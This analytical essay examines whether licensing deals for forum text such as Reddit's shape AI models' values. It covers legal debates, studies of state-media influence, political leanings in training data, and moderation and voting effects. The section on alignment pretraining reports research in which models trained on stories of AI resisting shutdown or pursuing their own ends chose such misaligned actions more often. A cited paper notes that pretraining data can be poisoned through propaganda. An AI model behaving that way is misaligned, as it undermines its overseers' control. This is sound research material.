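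The usual reply is that nobody could license everything a model needs. President Trump said in 2025 that paying for every article and book was "not doable". Stratton (2025) argues in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees* that developers could license publishers' works, and accuses them of putting speed ahead of copyright law. Michael D. Smith, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, sees promise in the growth from a handful of licences in early 2023 to hundreds in 2026, according to the National Press Foundation's *Navigating Copyright and the Future of Media in the Age of AI*. Jurcys and Fenwick put the number at about 280 by April 2026.

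Hundreds of contracts show that large owners can license their work, but they are much weaker evidence that a developer could do without unlicensed text. Stratton's claim about publishers and Sag's claim about the whole web may both be true.

Rights-holders mostly argue about money, but their case also implies that licences could move some power from a few developers to a larger number of sellers. A developer that scrapes data decides alone what to take and how to use it. If it needs a licence, the seller can refuse, set conditions or leave when the contract ends. Huffman told Semafor that he would like a relationship with every developer and doesn't want "one AI winner". Like Reddit, however, publishers can lose search visitors if they refuse Google, as Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* points out.

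Reddit's stated aims for these contracts are commercial. In Sources' *Steve Huffman on why AI won't kill Reddit*, published in February 2026, Huffman said he had come to judge them by whether they help people discover Reddit and find communities there. He described no ambition to shape what models value, which is some evidence that Reddit isn't seeking that influence.

Consent is the weakest part of the case when the seller is a platform. A newspaper group can usually consent for work it commissioned, but Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts. Sag explains that a company with only a non-exclusive licence to posts can't sue for copyright infringement. Consistent with this, the claims PPC Land lists in Reddit's suit against Anthropic are breach of contract, unjust enrichment, interference with property, interference with contracts and unfair competition, none of which is copyright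 infringement. Reddit is defending its control of access to the posts, and the users who wrote them are not parties to the licensing deal.

Few contributors can have expected this use when they joined Reddit years ago, though they did accept its terms. Radsch writes that most of the large platforms she examines changed their terms to permit AI training without explicitly notifying users, and that users who can opt out usually have to do so themselves. The US Federal Trade Commission has warned companies that such changes may be deceptive, as Jia and colleagues note. In *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, Heer (2026) doubts that Reddit's latest access restrictions have anything to do with respect for contributors, and adds that the company won't compensate them.

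Sellers also have a reason to exaggerate their importance. Search Engine Journal's *Reddit CEO Says LLMs 'Would Not Exist' Without Reddit Data* reports Huffman's claim that large language models "would not exist as we know them" without Reddit. He told Semafor that Reddit made up about a third of the training set in OpenAI's last public research paper, which he placed around GPT-2 or GPT-3. The GPT-2 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, rather than their comments, so the figure is a poor measure of how much Reddit conversation a model was trained on. If Huffman is even partly right, though, his claim supports much of the gatekeeper argument.

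### Licences as a barrier to new developers

Mark Lemley and Jacob Noti-Victor, two US law professors, begin by asking why AI companies sign data licences that weaken their own legal defence. The companies are fighting more than 40 lawsuits by arguing that training is fair use, a US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. The defence depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for a work. Courts increasingly count lost licence fees as harm if a market for such licences exists or is developing. By signing licences, the companies help to create that market.

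Lemley and Noti-Victor suggest that the companies may gain because the licences hurt their rivals more. OpenAI and a few others trained their early models without paying. If courts later decide that everyone must pay, a start-up will face the cost from its first day, while OpenAI, Google and Meta can afford it. They call this "anticompetitive acquiescence". They admit that a company might also sign simply to escape legal uncertainty, which makes its motives hard to establish. Lemley represents Anthropic and Stability AI in some of these cases and has represented Meta in others. His view of fair use therefore calls for caution, although the charge of raising rivals' costs is a criticism of the industry he defends.

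Weinberg (2024) thinks the companies' lawyers are trying to avoid creating such a market. He points to deals described as easier access to data through APIs rather than as licences to the data itself. He still expects the deals to make a court slightly more likely to find that a market exists. He adds that if training isn't fair use, a developer will need permission from every owner of every piece of data.

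Kristelia García, another legal scholar, is more concerned with the price of the deals. A start-up can't bid hundreds of millions of dollars for an archive or offer a publisher early access to advanced AI tools, so each large contract adds to a "data moat" around the companies that can. She also describes a loop in which a company uses exclusive content to attract an audience, trains AI on the audience's behaviour and uses that AI to make its platform more attractive. She sees xAI's purchase of Twitter as part of this trend.

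García assumes that the important contracts are exclusive, although most licences aren't. Peukert's version of the argument also applies to non-exclusive licences. Whatever the price of a large licence, a developer needs lawyers and engineers to negotiate, audit and integrate it, and a small developer has less revenue to pay them. He adds that preferential terms, volume discounts or early access can have much the same effect as an exclusive contract.

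Jing disputes the legal part of this argument in *Fears of "Anticompetitive Acquiescence" in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism*. Copyright owners have little incentive to sue start-ups with no money, so a precedent that requires licences may never affect those start-ups. Some sellers also deal with smaller buyers. A speaker at a 2025 panel, covered in Publishers Weekly's *As Industry Demands AI Licensing Frameworks, Emerging Tech Can Help*, said that Condé Nast was negotiating with both major and smaller AI companies.

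Jing's reply helps a start-up only while it has little money. Once it raises funding or attracts a buyer, it becomes worth suing, and investors know this in advance. Licences can also put investors off. Jurcys and Fenwick quote a backer of the AI music company Suno who said he probably wouldn't have invested if it had started with record-label deals, because he thought it needed to build its product "without constraints".

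People who hold the open-access view disagree about the remedy. Lemley and Noti-Victor want courts to give existing deals little weight, so that developers can still train without paying if training is fair use. García and Peukert would let owners charge for their content but would use the law to open it to other developers on standard terms, so owners could not choose their buyers.

The open-access view matters more for model values if the developer view is correct. If companies set values in post-training, the number of companies that can afford to build a competitive model determines how many sets of values the public can choose from. A licence could then affect values by keeping a new developer out of the market, even if the licensed text did not change any model's opinions.

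### Contributors deciding together

The commons view holds that contributors and communities should decide collectively how developers may use what they write. Reddit and Google will not notice if a single user who objects to a licence deletes her posts or leaves, but they would find it harder to ignore a million users acting together.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that competition pushes the price of information towards zero because copying it costs almost nothing. People who produce information therefore struggle to earn a return, while companies that can gather and process huge amounts of it capture most of the value. AI widens this gap by making the processing far more efficient. Vincent et al. warn that, at the extreme, this could lead to a "capital singularity", in which a few actors,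 or even one, hold most of the money, information and market power.

Their remedy is for journalists, researchers, online communities and other groups to pool control of their information and appoint trusted representatives to bargain over it. The bargaining would cover payment, reporting requirements and limits on what developers do with the data. These limits make the proposal relevant to model values, because a group of forum contributors could, for example, forbid a developer from treating their votes as a measure of which answers are good.

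Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that union pressure has won journalists at Le Monde 25% of the newspaper's licensing revenue. In an earlier blog post, *Reddit, StackOverflow, and Europe all trending towards data dignity*, Vincent acknowledged that executives at Reddit and Stack Overflow might be the main beneficiaries of data payments. But he was optimistic because platforms depend on their users for new material, and users can press them for a share.

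Vincent and colleagues doubt that other remedies would be enough. AI companies have the political influence to weaken regulation, and governments struggle to coordinate across borders. Openly available models may stay behind the best commercial ones, and profiting from them may still take a lot of capital. They make this last point to people who would rely on open models to spread power, but it also applies to a start-up that can get all the data it wants and can't afford the computers.

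Sag objects to collective payment because nobody can reliably trace which works influenced a model's output. A collecting society would therefore have to divide its income equally among everyone who had ever posted anything, and most shares would be too small to be worth sending. This is a serious problem for paying individuals but less serious for setting conditions, because a group can insist that a developer publish its filtering rules without knowing what each comment contributed.

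A more basic difficulty is that most people affected by a chatbot's advice have never posted on the forums it was trained on, and a union of Reddit users would have no duty to represent them. The union's leaders could become gatekeepers, although members could at least vote them out. Collective bargaining also requires the power to withhold text. Vincent and colleagues urge producers to distribute their work in ways that stop developers from training on it without negotiating. Anyone who wants the web to stay open to small developers has reason to object to this.

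Some people support more than one of these views. In *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*, Radsch's organisation, the Open Markets Institute, calls for both collective bargaining and a statutory payment scheme. Peukert gives arguments for both the gatekeeper and open-access views.

### Where the views part

The table compares the five views on the premises of the gatekeeper argument. Some entries are inferences, because few writers address all four.

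| View | Source text shapes values | Developers favour licensed text | Few companies control it | Contributors have no say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer | Only as far as post-training allows | Perhaps for retrieval, but it matters little in training | Possibly, but developers still decide | Possibly, but developers still decide |
| Rights-holder | Yes, when sellers stress their importance | Yes, because it is better and lawful | Less so as more owners sign | No, because owners consent and users accept terms |
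| Open-access | Yes, for Peukert; others focus on competition | Yes, because it is better or legally safer | Yes, and few companies can afford it | Largely a side issue |
| Commons | Yes, since contributors supply what models learn | Not essential to the argument | Yes | True now, but organising could change it |

The disagreements come down to six points:

- **Whether the effect of source text survives post-training.** If it doesn't, the gatekeeper argument can apply only to retrieval.
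- **Whether moderators and voters change the judgements in the text.** They might mostly remove spam and rudeness, which would affect a model's manners more than its values.
- **Whether a licence gives a source more weight than scraping would.** Without that extra weight, the complaint is about popular websites, and ending the contracts would change little.
- **Whether licences themselves keep small developers out.** The cost of computing power might exclude them even if all text were free.
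- **Whose consent counts.** Rights-holders point to the owner or to the terms that users accepted. Supporters of the commons view want contributors to decide together, and neither answer gives a vote to people who only use the chatbot.
- **Whether contributors can organise well enough to bargain.** If they can't, the practical choice is between leaving decisions to companies and asking governments to set the terms.

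## Does the source of training text change a model's values?

The gatekeeper and developer views differ on whether the judgements in a forum's text survive post-training. Researchers have tested this mostly on text that did not come from forums, and the most thorough work is about governments that control the press.

### Six studies of state media

Waight and colleagues published six linked studies in *Nature* in 2026. Five are about China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts articles that newspapers print. The researchers argue that influence through training text is the best explanation for the six results together, though they do not treat any single study as decisive.

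The researchers first looked for state text in CulturaX, an open multilingual training collection derived from Common Crawl. They compared its 189 million Chinese-language documents with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official doctrine. They counted two documents as a match if the overlap between their five-word sequences scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above this threshold and judged that at least 85% involved copying, either from each other or from a common source.

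About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the state's wording reached the collection through copies elsewhere.

Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state text, gave each model the first ten words and checked how closely it reproduced the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. This is good evidence that the models had trained on the text, but it doesn't show that the text changed their opinions.

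Only the third of the six studies tests cause directly. The researchers took Llama 2, which had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled papers on similar topics, or ordinary web pages. They gave every version the same English-language fine-tuning and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a version with no added text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers were judged more favourable almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two sets raised this figure by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original version answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

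In this experiment, the model learned from the Chinese documents near the end of training, and later text tends to have more effect. Waight and colleagues therefore present the result as a plausible mechanism. They do not know how closely the experiment resembles training at commercial developers.

The fourth study looked for signs of the same mechanism in commercial models. A model draws more heavily on text in the language of the question, so state media should make its answers about China more favourable in Chinese than in English. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that the nine research assistants judging them could not tell which was which. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

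A larger version used language models as judges. The answer to the Chinese question won 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the bigger Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. It used 822 questions from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites.

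The results of these audits have other possible explanations. Chinese text written without official involvement may still be more favorable to China than English text, and the ordinary web pages in the third study moved Llama 2 in that direction. A developer's fine-tuning may also differ between languages.

The sixth study covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the people who speak its national language, so that one media system supplies most of the text in that language. The researchers asked four commercial models about 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English. The less free a country's press was on Reporters Without Borders' index, the more the national-language answers favoured its government. Where the press was freest, the two sets of answers barely differed, or the national-language ones were slightly more critical. The pattern mostly disappeared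 when the questions were about the United States or China, so it is unlikely that some languages simply produce politer answers. But countries with a free press also tend to be richer and to have more text online, and a correlation across 37 countries can't separate these causes.

The models in the published audits date from 2024 or earlier. Waight and colleagues report that they replicated the memorisation study, the China audit and the 37-country audit on the newest models at publication, and they present the replications on a companion website. They also repeated the added-pretraining experiment on Llama 3.1 and got much the same result.

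DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions. A Chinese developer answers to Chinese regulators and may also train on more Chinese text, so the figure doesn't separate the developer's influence from that of the training text. Still, who builds the model seems to matter at least as much as the language of the question.

### How far the comparison with a forum holds

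An institution can influence a model without having authority over its developer. Waight and colleagues expect this influence to extend beyond governments, and a small analysis of what models say about vaccine schedules in different countries suggests that it does. They think the influence will be strongest when an institution produces a critical mass of some kind of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and is used mainly in one country.

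Reddit probably has enough personal advice and product opinions to influence a model, but its text is much less consistent than scripted articles. Those articles repeat official wording, whereas forum users argue and phrase the same opinion in many ways. This inconsistency probably reduces Reddit's influence, because scripted articles shifted Llama 2 more than unscripted state news on similar topics did. Reddit posts are also mostly in English, the most plentiful language in training data. On a narrow subject, though, a forum could be nearly the only source, which might have some of the same effect as writing in a scarce language.

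States can also censor criticism across much of the web, which no moderator can do. Licensing further weakens the comparison between states and platforms. Waight and colleagues point out that state outlets often leave their articles free to read, while independent newspapers charge for theirs or sue developers that take them. Free text ends up in training collections. A platform that blocks crawlers and sells access does the opposite of what a propagandist would do, because it keeps its influence over developers that pay but loses some over those that don't.

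Some forum posts can reach training data without a licensing deal, because people quote and copy them elsewhere. Developers also collect text from comment sections and other open discussion areas. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that text outsiders post there could end up in pretraining data.

### Political leanings in open training collections

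Ceron and colleagues examined training text that nobody had coordinated. They sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six collections used to train the Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia models, and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, about 5.4% of the pretraining documents and about 2.5% of the post-training documents had a visible leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in the four pretraining collections, and by 6.3 to one in the examples for Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning.

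They then compared text and models on eight policy issues, such as restricting migration and expanding the welfare state. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the text's score on that policy is (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*), which runs from −1 to 1. Across the eight issues, the scores for the text and for the model trained on it had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is the maximum. Before any post-training, Olmo 3's scores already had a correlation of 0.92 with those of its main pretraining collection. After fine-tuning, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the fine-tuning examples.

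This looks like strong support for the idea that models absorb the politics of their text, but Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association and do not claim that changing the text would change the model in proportion. Their own figures show why. The four pretraining collections resemble one another so closely that their scores have an average correlation of 0.96. Suppose a model has a correlation *a* with the collection it learned from, and that collection has a correlation *b* with another. The model's correlation with the second collection must then be at least

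*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

With *a* = 0.92 and *b* = 0.96, the minimum correlation is 0.77. Olmo 3 would therefore match a collection it had never seen almost as well as its own. The high correlations show that models and web text lean the same way, but we can't tell from them which text was responsible. Eight issues are also very few data points.

Different teams assembled the four collections with different filters, yet the results were nearly the same. This similarity makes it harder to blame one forum for the politics of chatbots. Removing a single site would probably not change a model's general position between left and right, unless that site's opinions had already spread across the web.

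### Experiments that change the mix

To show that training text changes a model's values, researchers need to train otherwise identical models on different text. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this to test whether models come to behave like the AI systems they read about. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added documents to ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total, that language models had written about AI systems in difficult situations. These systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

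The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. One action in each was misaligned, meaning it served the AI's own ends against the wishes of the people responsible for it, for example by avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose that action before any post-training. The added documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

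| Training text | Situations the documents covered | Situations they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Changing about 1% of the text had a very large effect in one direction, and that effect carried over to new situations. The effect in the other direction was small and did not carry over.

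The added documents are a poor stand-in for forum posts because they are more uniform than any forum. The researchers commissioned about 2,800 of them for each question in the first set, all making the same choice and explaining it. The filtering result is closer to what happens with a platform, because it involves text that people wrote for their own reasons. Removing that text lowered the misaligned share by 14 points on the first set and 18 on the second, but the filter had to take out 9.3% of the pretraining data.

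Timing mattered as well as quantity. In further runs, Tice and colleagues added the documents about well-behaved AI only at the end of training. Before post-training, these late additions changed the models more than documents spread throughout training did. After post-training, the model trained on such documents from the beginning chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model given them only in the last 1% of its training. The late batch was 500 million tokens, about 0.09% of that model's training data.

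The models were small, and the cost of training limited the team to one run of each kind. Choosing between two written options is also very different from giving someone advice. But the experiment refutes the strongest version of the dilution argument, that a source supplying 1% of the text can't matter.

### What post-training removes and what it leaves

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training and tested them again, this time with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the one given documents about well-behaved AI did so 9% of the time, which narrowed the gap between them from 36 points to 25. The model that had read about badly behaved AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model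 that has seen a lot of it. If so, reading a source isn't enough to predict its final effect, since a forum full of cruelty might leave a model better prepared to reject cruelty.

The study's post-training was simpler than a commercial developer's. It left out reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, and its safety examples covered misuse and toxic language, not the behaviour being tested. Post-training that targeted this behaviour directly might have closed the gap.

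The main evidence for the developer view comes from Bhatia and colleagues, who measured the positions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout post-training. Supervised fine-tuning changed these positions quickly. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and the probability got close to its peak within the first 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the average probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15.

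The training examples explain the difference. On the topics the team tested, 72% of the WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive, though neither collection exists to teach opinions. So the source of the text did change the model's values here. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from another company's chatbot, since OpenAI's model wrote the answers in it.

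Bhatia and colleagues also tested whether preference optimisation is always as weak as it was on standard data, using 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. One common method moved the model strongly towards the chosen side if fine-tuning had already made it lean that way, and only part of the way if it hadn't. Another method, which penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, barely changed it. A developer can therefore change a model's opinions this way, but it needs pairs of answers that disagree about the opinion in question. The team did not vary pretraining, so its results can't show how much of the pretraining text's influence remains.

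Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported similar evidence in an informal update. Most of the safety-related properties they examined in Gemini seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. They caution against assuming that this holds for other models. In a follow-up, they reported that removing fine-tuning examples with an unwanted trait is often surprisingly ineffective at removing the trait from the model. This weakens the developer view a little, because a company may control every training example and still fail to remove a trait.

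Pretraining can also affect the reward models that developers use to correct a language model. A reward model scores answers so that training can favour the better ones, and developers usually build it from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based models tended to rank words about relationships, such as "love", higher, while the Llama-based models tended to favour words about individual achievement, such as "freedom".

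The team then trained its own reward models from both families on the same preference data. The gap shrank as the number of preferences grew, and about 100,000 removed most of it. With models from a third family, Qwen, the gap remained at 100,000. Another group's reward models still had a striking gap after more than 630,000 preferences, although that group's method is designed to preserve more of the original model.

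Gemma and Llama differ in their design and post-training as well as in their training text. Christian and colleagues found the same split in versions without post-training, so it starts before that stage, but they can't trace it to any particular source.

They also set out the mathematics of reward training, which helps to explain why some of the original model survives. Write *p*(*y*) for the original model's probability of giving the answer *y* to a question, and *r*(*y*) for the score that the reward model gives it. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability is proportional to

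*p*(*y*) × exp(*β r*(*y*)),

where *β* sets how strongly training follows the scores. For any two answers, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by exp(*β* × the difference in their scores). Suppose that after pretraining and fine-tuning, a model is four times as likely to tell the woman to refuse her brother the loan as to tell her to lend the money. If the reward model scores the two replies equally, the multiplier is exp(0) = 1, and the model stays four times as likely to tell her to refuse.

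Post-training has the most effect on judgements where its examples and scores favour one answer over another. Developers have obvious reasons to write examples about immigration, weapons or suicide, but much less reason to write any about loans between siblings. Whatever the model learned about such loans from a forum is therefore more likely to remain, though general fine-tuning may still weaken it. When Waight and colleagues translated their fine-tuning examples into Chinese, the effect of the scripted news shrank, even though the examples were general instructions that did not rebut state media.

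### How much of the mix one forum could supply

The argument that one source hardly matters relies on the size of training collections. The calculation below uses Reddit's count of new posts and the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. The other inputs are illustrative assumptions.

At the pace of late 2025, Reddit's users write about 4.4 billion posts and comments a year. If these average 50 tokens each, they total 220 billion tokens. If filters discard nine-tenths of them, the remaining 22 billion would make up 0.37% of a training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens. That share is small, but 22 billion tokens is about 470 times the yearly output of The New York Times, by the figures Sag and his colleague used. Several years of archives would add more.

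If the developer used all 22 billion tokens seven times, the most times Olmo 3's developers used any page, and kept the mix the same size, the forum's share would rise to 2.6%.

Neither percentage applies to a particular subject. Let *s* be the forum's share of the whole mix, *f* the fraction of its text that concerns some topic, and *g* the fraction of all other text that does. The odds that a piece of text on the topic comes from the forum are

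(*s* / (1 − *s*)) × (*f* / *g*).

Suppose that 2% of the forum's text is about family money disputes, compared with 0.02% of everything else. The forum then supplies 27% of the text on the subject if the developer uses it once, and 73% if the developer uses it seven times. Suppose also that 90% of the forum's advice is to refuse the loan, compared with 60% elsewhere.

| Use of forum text | Share of the mix | Share of text on family loans | Advice to refuse, all sources |
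|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Once | 0.37% | 27% | 68% |
| Seven times | 2.6% | 73% | 82% |

For a subject that people discuss as often elsewhere as on the forum, such as abortion, *f* and *g* are about equal. The forum's share of the text on that subject is therefore about the same as its share of the mix, and using its text once would raise the 60% only to 60.1%. This makes the dilution argument convincing for the big public controversies that most studies of model values measure. The argument is much weaker for hobbies, products, illnesses and family quarrels, where a forum may be the main place people write.

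Waight and colleagues measured this concentration in Chinese documents. State-coordinated text made up 1.64% of the documents overall but as much as 24% of those on some political subjects. The family-loan example isn't based on such measurements, and its effect would be smaller if the ratio of *f* to *g* were lower. The last column of the table describes only the text. A model trained on that text might exaggerate the majority view, or post-training might teach it to present both sides.

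A forum's share can rise for a while when a topic is new. In the first weeks after a product launch or a new law, forum users may have written most of what exists about it, and a licensee with a live feed gets their posts before slower writers have published anything. This helps retrieval most, but it also helps training if the developer adds recent text near the end, when Tice and colleagues found that small amounts have the most effect. In one late stage of Olmo 3's training, questions made from Reddit threads had about 16 times the share shown in the second row of the table, although they were mostly academic.

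The calculation leaves out one other way a forum can influence a model, which is through votes that help select or rank text from other sites. It also measures the forum's effect rather than the contract's. The contract adds to that effect only if it leads to heavier use of the forum's posts, or to newer posts, than scraping would.

### An experiment that could settle it

None of the studies above compares a model before and after its developer signed a licence. Comparing ChatGPT's answers from before and after OpenAI's 2024 deal with Reddit would not be enough, because OpenAI changed its models in many other ways over the same period. A proper test would train several versions of one model and vary only the forum text. Four versions would do:

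- one with no text from the forum, and with other web text in its place
- one with a scraped copy of the forum, at the weight that ordinary filters give it
- one with the licensed feed, including the newer posts, at the weight a licensee really uses
- one with the same amount of conversation from other sites on the same subjects

Comparing the first two versions would measure the effect of the forum, and comparing the second and third would measure the effect of the licence. The fourth version is a control, because any large body of casual conversation might make a model blunter or more personal, and researchers could easily mistake that for the influence of one platform.

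All four versions would need the same post-training, ideally repeated with two recipes, one general and one aimed at the values in question. Researchers could then measure the versions' positions with free-form questions, as Bhatia and colleagues did, on subjects where the forum is a main source and on subjects where it isn't. If the dilution arithmetic is right, the versions should differ much more on the first group. Equal differences on both groups would suggest a change in general style.

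Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for each of their models. Training each version three times, to separate real effects from chance, would take about 240,000 hours. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, that would cost $600,000, or 1% of what Google reportedly pays Reddit in a year. Sharing one early training run and varying only the last tenth of training would cut the total to roughly 40,000 hours, but it would miss any effect the forum's text has earlier in training.

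Outsiders could run most of this, but unlike Google and OpenAI, they would have to guess what the licensed feed contains and how heavily a developer uses it. Testing a small model might also underestimate the effect. In the China audits, the gap between languages was wider in larger models, and Christian and colleagues found that the contrast between Gemma and Llama generally grew with model size. But commercial models go through heavier post-training than any model in these experiments, so the test could instead overestimate the effect.

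If Google's contract with Reddit lapses while OpenAI's continues, researchers will have a rough natural experiment. They could track whether Gemini's answers on subjects often discussed on forums drift away from ChatGPT's over the following year. Finding no drift would prove little, because Google might keep training on the posts it already has.

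## Do moderation and voting decide what models learn to value?

Moderators and voters shape a forum's text before a developer receives it. Moderators remove some posts, and their rules discourage people from writing others. Developers can then use vote scores as a quality filter to choose a model's training text, or as preference labels that mark which of two answers is better.

Removal causes many of the public arguments about these four channels, but simple arithmetic suggests that it shifts the balance of opinion less than votes or self-censorship can.

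### Removing posts

Reddit's figures for the second half of 2025 imply that moderators removed about 3.7% of what users wrote. *Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices* (2023), a study of Reddit threads about news links, found average removal rates between 2% and 3%. Rates on individual forums can differ a lot from the average. On r/bicycling, moderators removed 2% of comments under links to reliable news sites and 19% of those under links to unreliable ones.

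Spam and abuse must account for much of this, but some moderators also remove opinions they dislike. *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation* (Huang, Choi and Wan, 2024) examined removed comments from 1.2 million Reddit users, estimating people's politics from their language and networks. It found that moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments that differed from their own political orientation. The study covered more than a hundred communities, and Huang said in an interview that the bias was not limited to one side (Godfrey, 2024, *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*). On a scale from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat), users averaged 58 and moderators 62 (Dataconomy, 2024), so the two groups are not far apart.

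Comments that oppose a forum's politics may also be ruder, which is hard to rule out with data from a real site, but experiments can control for rudeness. Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet* describes three studies, led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, in which online workers chose which comments to delete from a fictional blog. People who strongly identified with a political cause deleted almost 30% of the comments that opposed their views and about 16% of those they found agreeable. Other participants deleted about 20% of each. The bias appeared whether or not the opposing comments used offensive language. The studies did not involve real moderators, but people who volunteer to run a political forum may well be strongly committed.

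Even biased removal changes the overall mix of opinions only slightly. Suppose 60% of a forum's comments support one position, and the moderators share it. If they remove 2% of the comments they agree with and 6% of those they oppose, they remove 3.6% in total, close to Reddit's actual rate. The majority's share of the remaining comments rises to 61%. At the experiment's much higher removal rates of 16% and 30%, it rises to 64%.

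Closing a whole forum removes far more. In 2020 Reddit banned r/The_Donald, a far-right forum, and r/ChapoTrapHouse, a far-left one, for breaking its rules, including one against promoting violence. *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (2024) reports 44.7 million comments in the two forums between July 2016 and the end of 2019. Older copies of Reddit may still contain those comments, but nobody has been able to post in either forum since the ban.

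### Discouraging people from writing

Huang and his co-authors also found that users posted less political speech in a forum after its moderators had removed their comments. If half the minority in a 60/40 forum stopped writing, the majority's share would rise to 75%, a much larger change than the removals themselves would cause.

*A System for Dynamically Tracking Content Moderation on Reddit* (Baker and Kadiyala, 2026) summarises research showing that downvotes also influence what people post later, even if no moderator steps in. It cites a study in which newcomers who fitted a forum's norms poorly were unlikely to keep participating. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) uses a theoretical model to argue that even neutral moderation can polarise what people write.

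A forum's text also reflects its written rules. Reddit's r/legaladvice treats personal anecdotes as off-topic, and r/depression discourages advice. A study of highly upvoted comments (Goyal and colleagues, described below) did not find that r/legaladvice rewards personal experience or that r/depression rewards guidance. Moderators could have produced this pattern by removing comments, so it doesn't prove that users censored themselves.

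Self-censorship is the hardest of these effects for developers to undo, because they can change a filter or ignore vote scores but can't recover arguments that nobody posted.

### Votes as a quality filter

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of about 8 million web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma (upvotes minus downvotes). To select training text for GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish WebText and other curated collections from ordinary web pages, then used the classifier's scores to choose pages from Common Crawl (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). Reddit votes therefore affected the selection of pages that no Reddit user had shared.

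Open developers still use votes this way, but mostly from ELI5, the forum for simple explanations. *DataComp-LM* trained its filter on top-voted answers with a score of at least 5, from threads with at least three comments and a question score of at least 0. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, took its web pages from the top 10% selected by such a filter. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on models small enough to run on personal devices, also lists ELI5 among its filter's good examples.

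*Olmo 3* sorted pages into 24 topics and then ranked them by quality within each topic, so a page about politics was ranked against other pages about politics. In one example, the bottom 40% of pages are removed and only the top 5% appear the maximum seven times. The filter can change which political writing a model is trained on most, even if the total amount stays the same.

This filter probably affects style more than opinion. According to *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021), ELI5's rules require questions that seek objective explanations of well-established facts, and answers that a layperson can understand. Rules that moderators wrote for one forum have thus helped define good writing for whole training collections. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found that an ELI5-based filter gave the lowest possible score to many well-written,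 informative pages. The paper suggests that the filter may have learned to treat news articles and other text that isn't in question-and-answer form as low quality. A model trained on fewer news reports and more confident explanations might sound more certain, but its political views wouldn't necessarily shift left or right.

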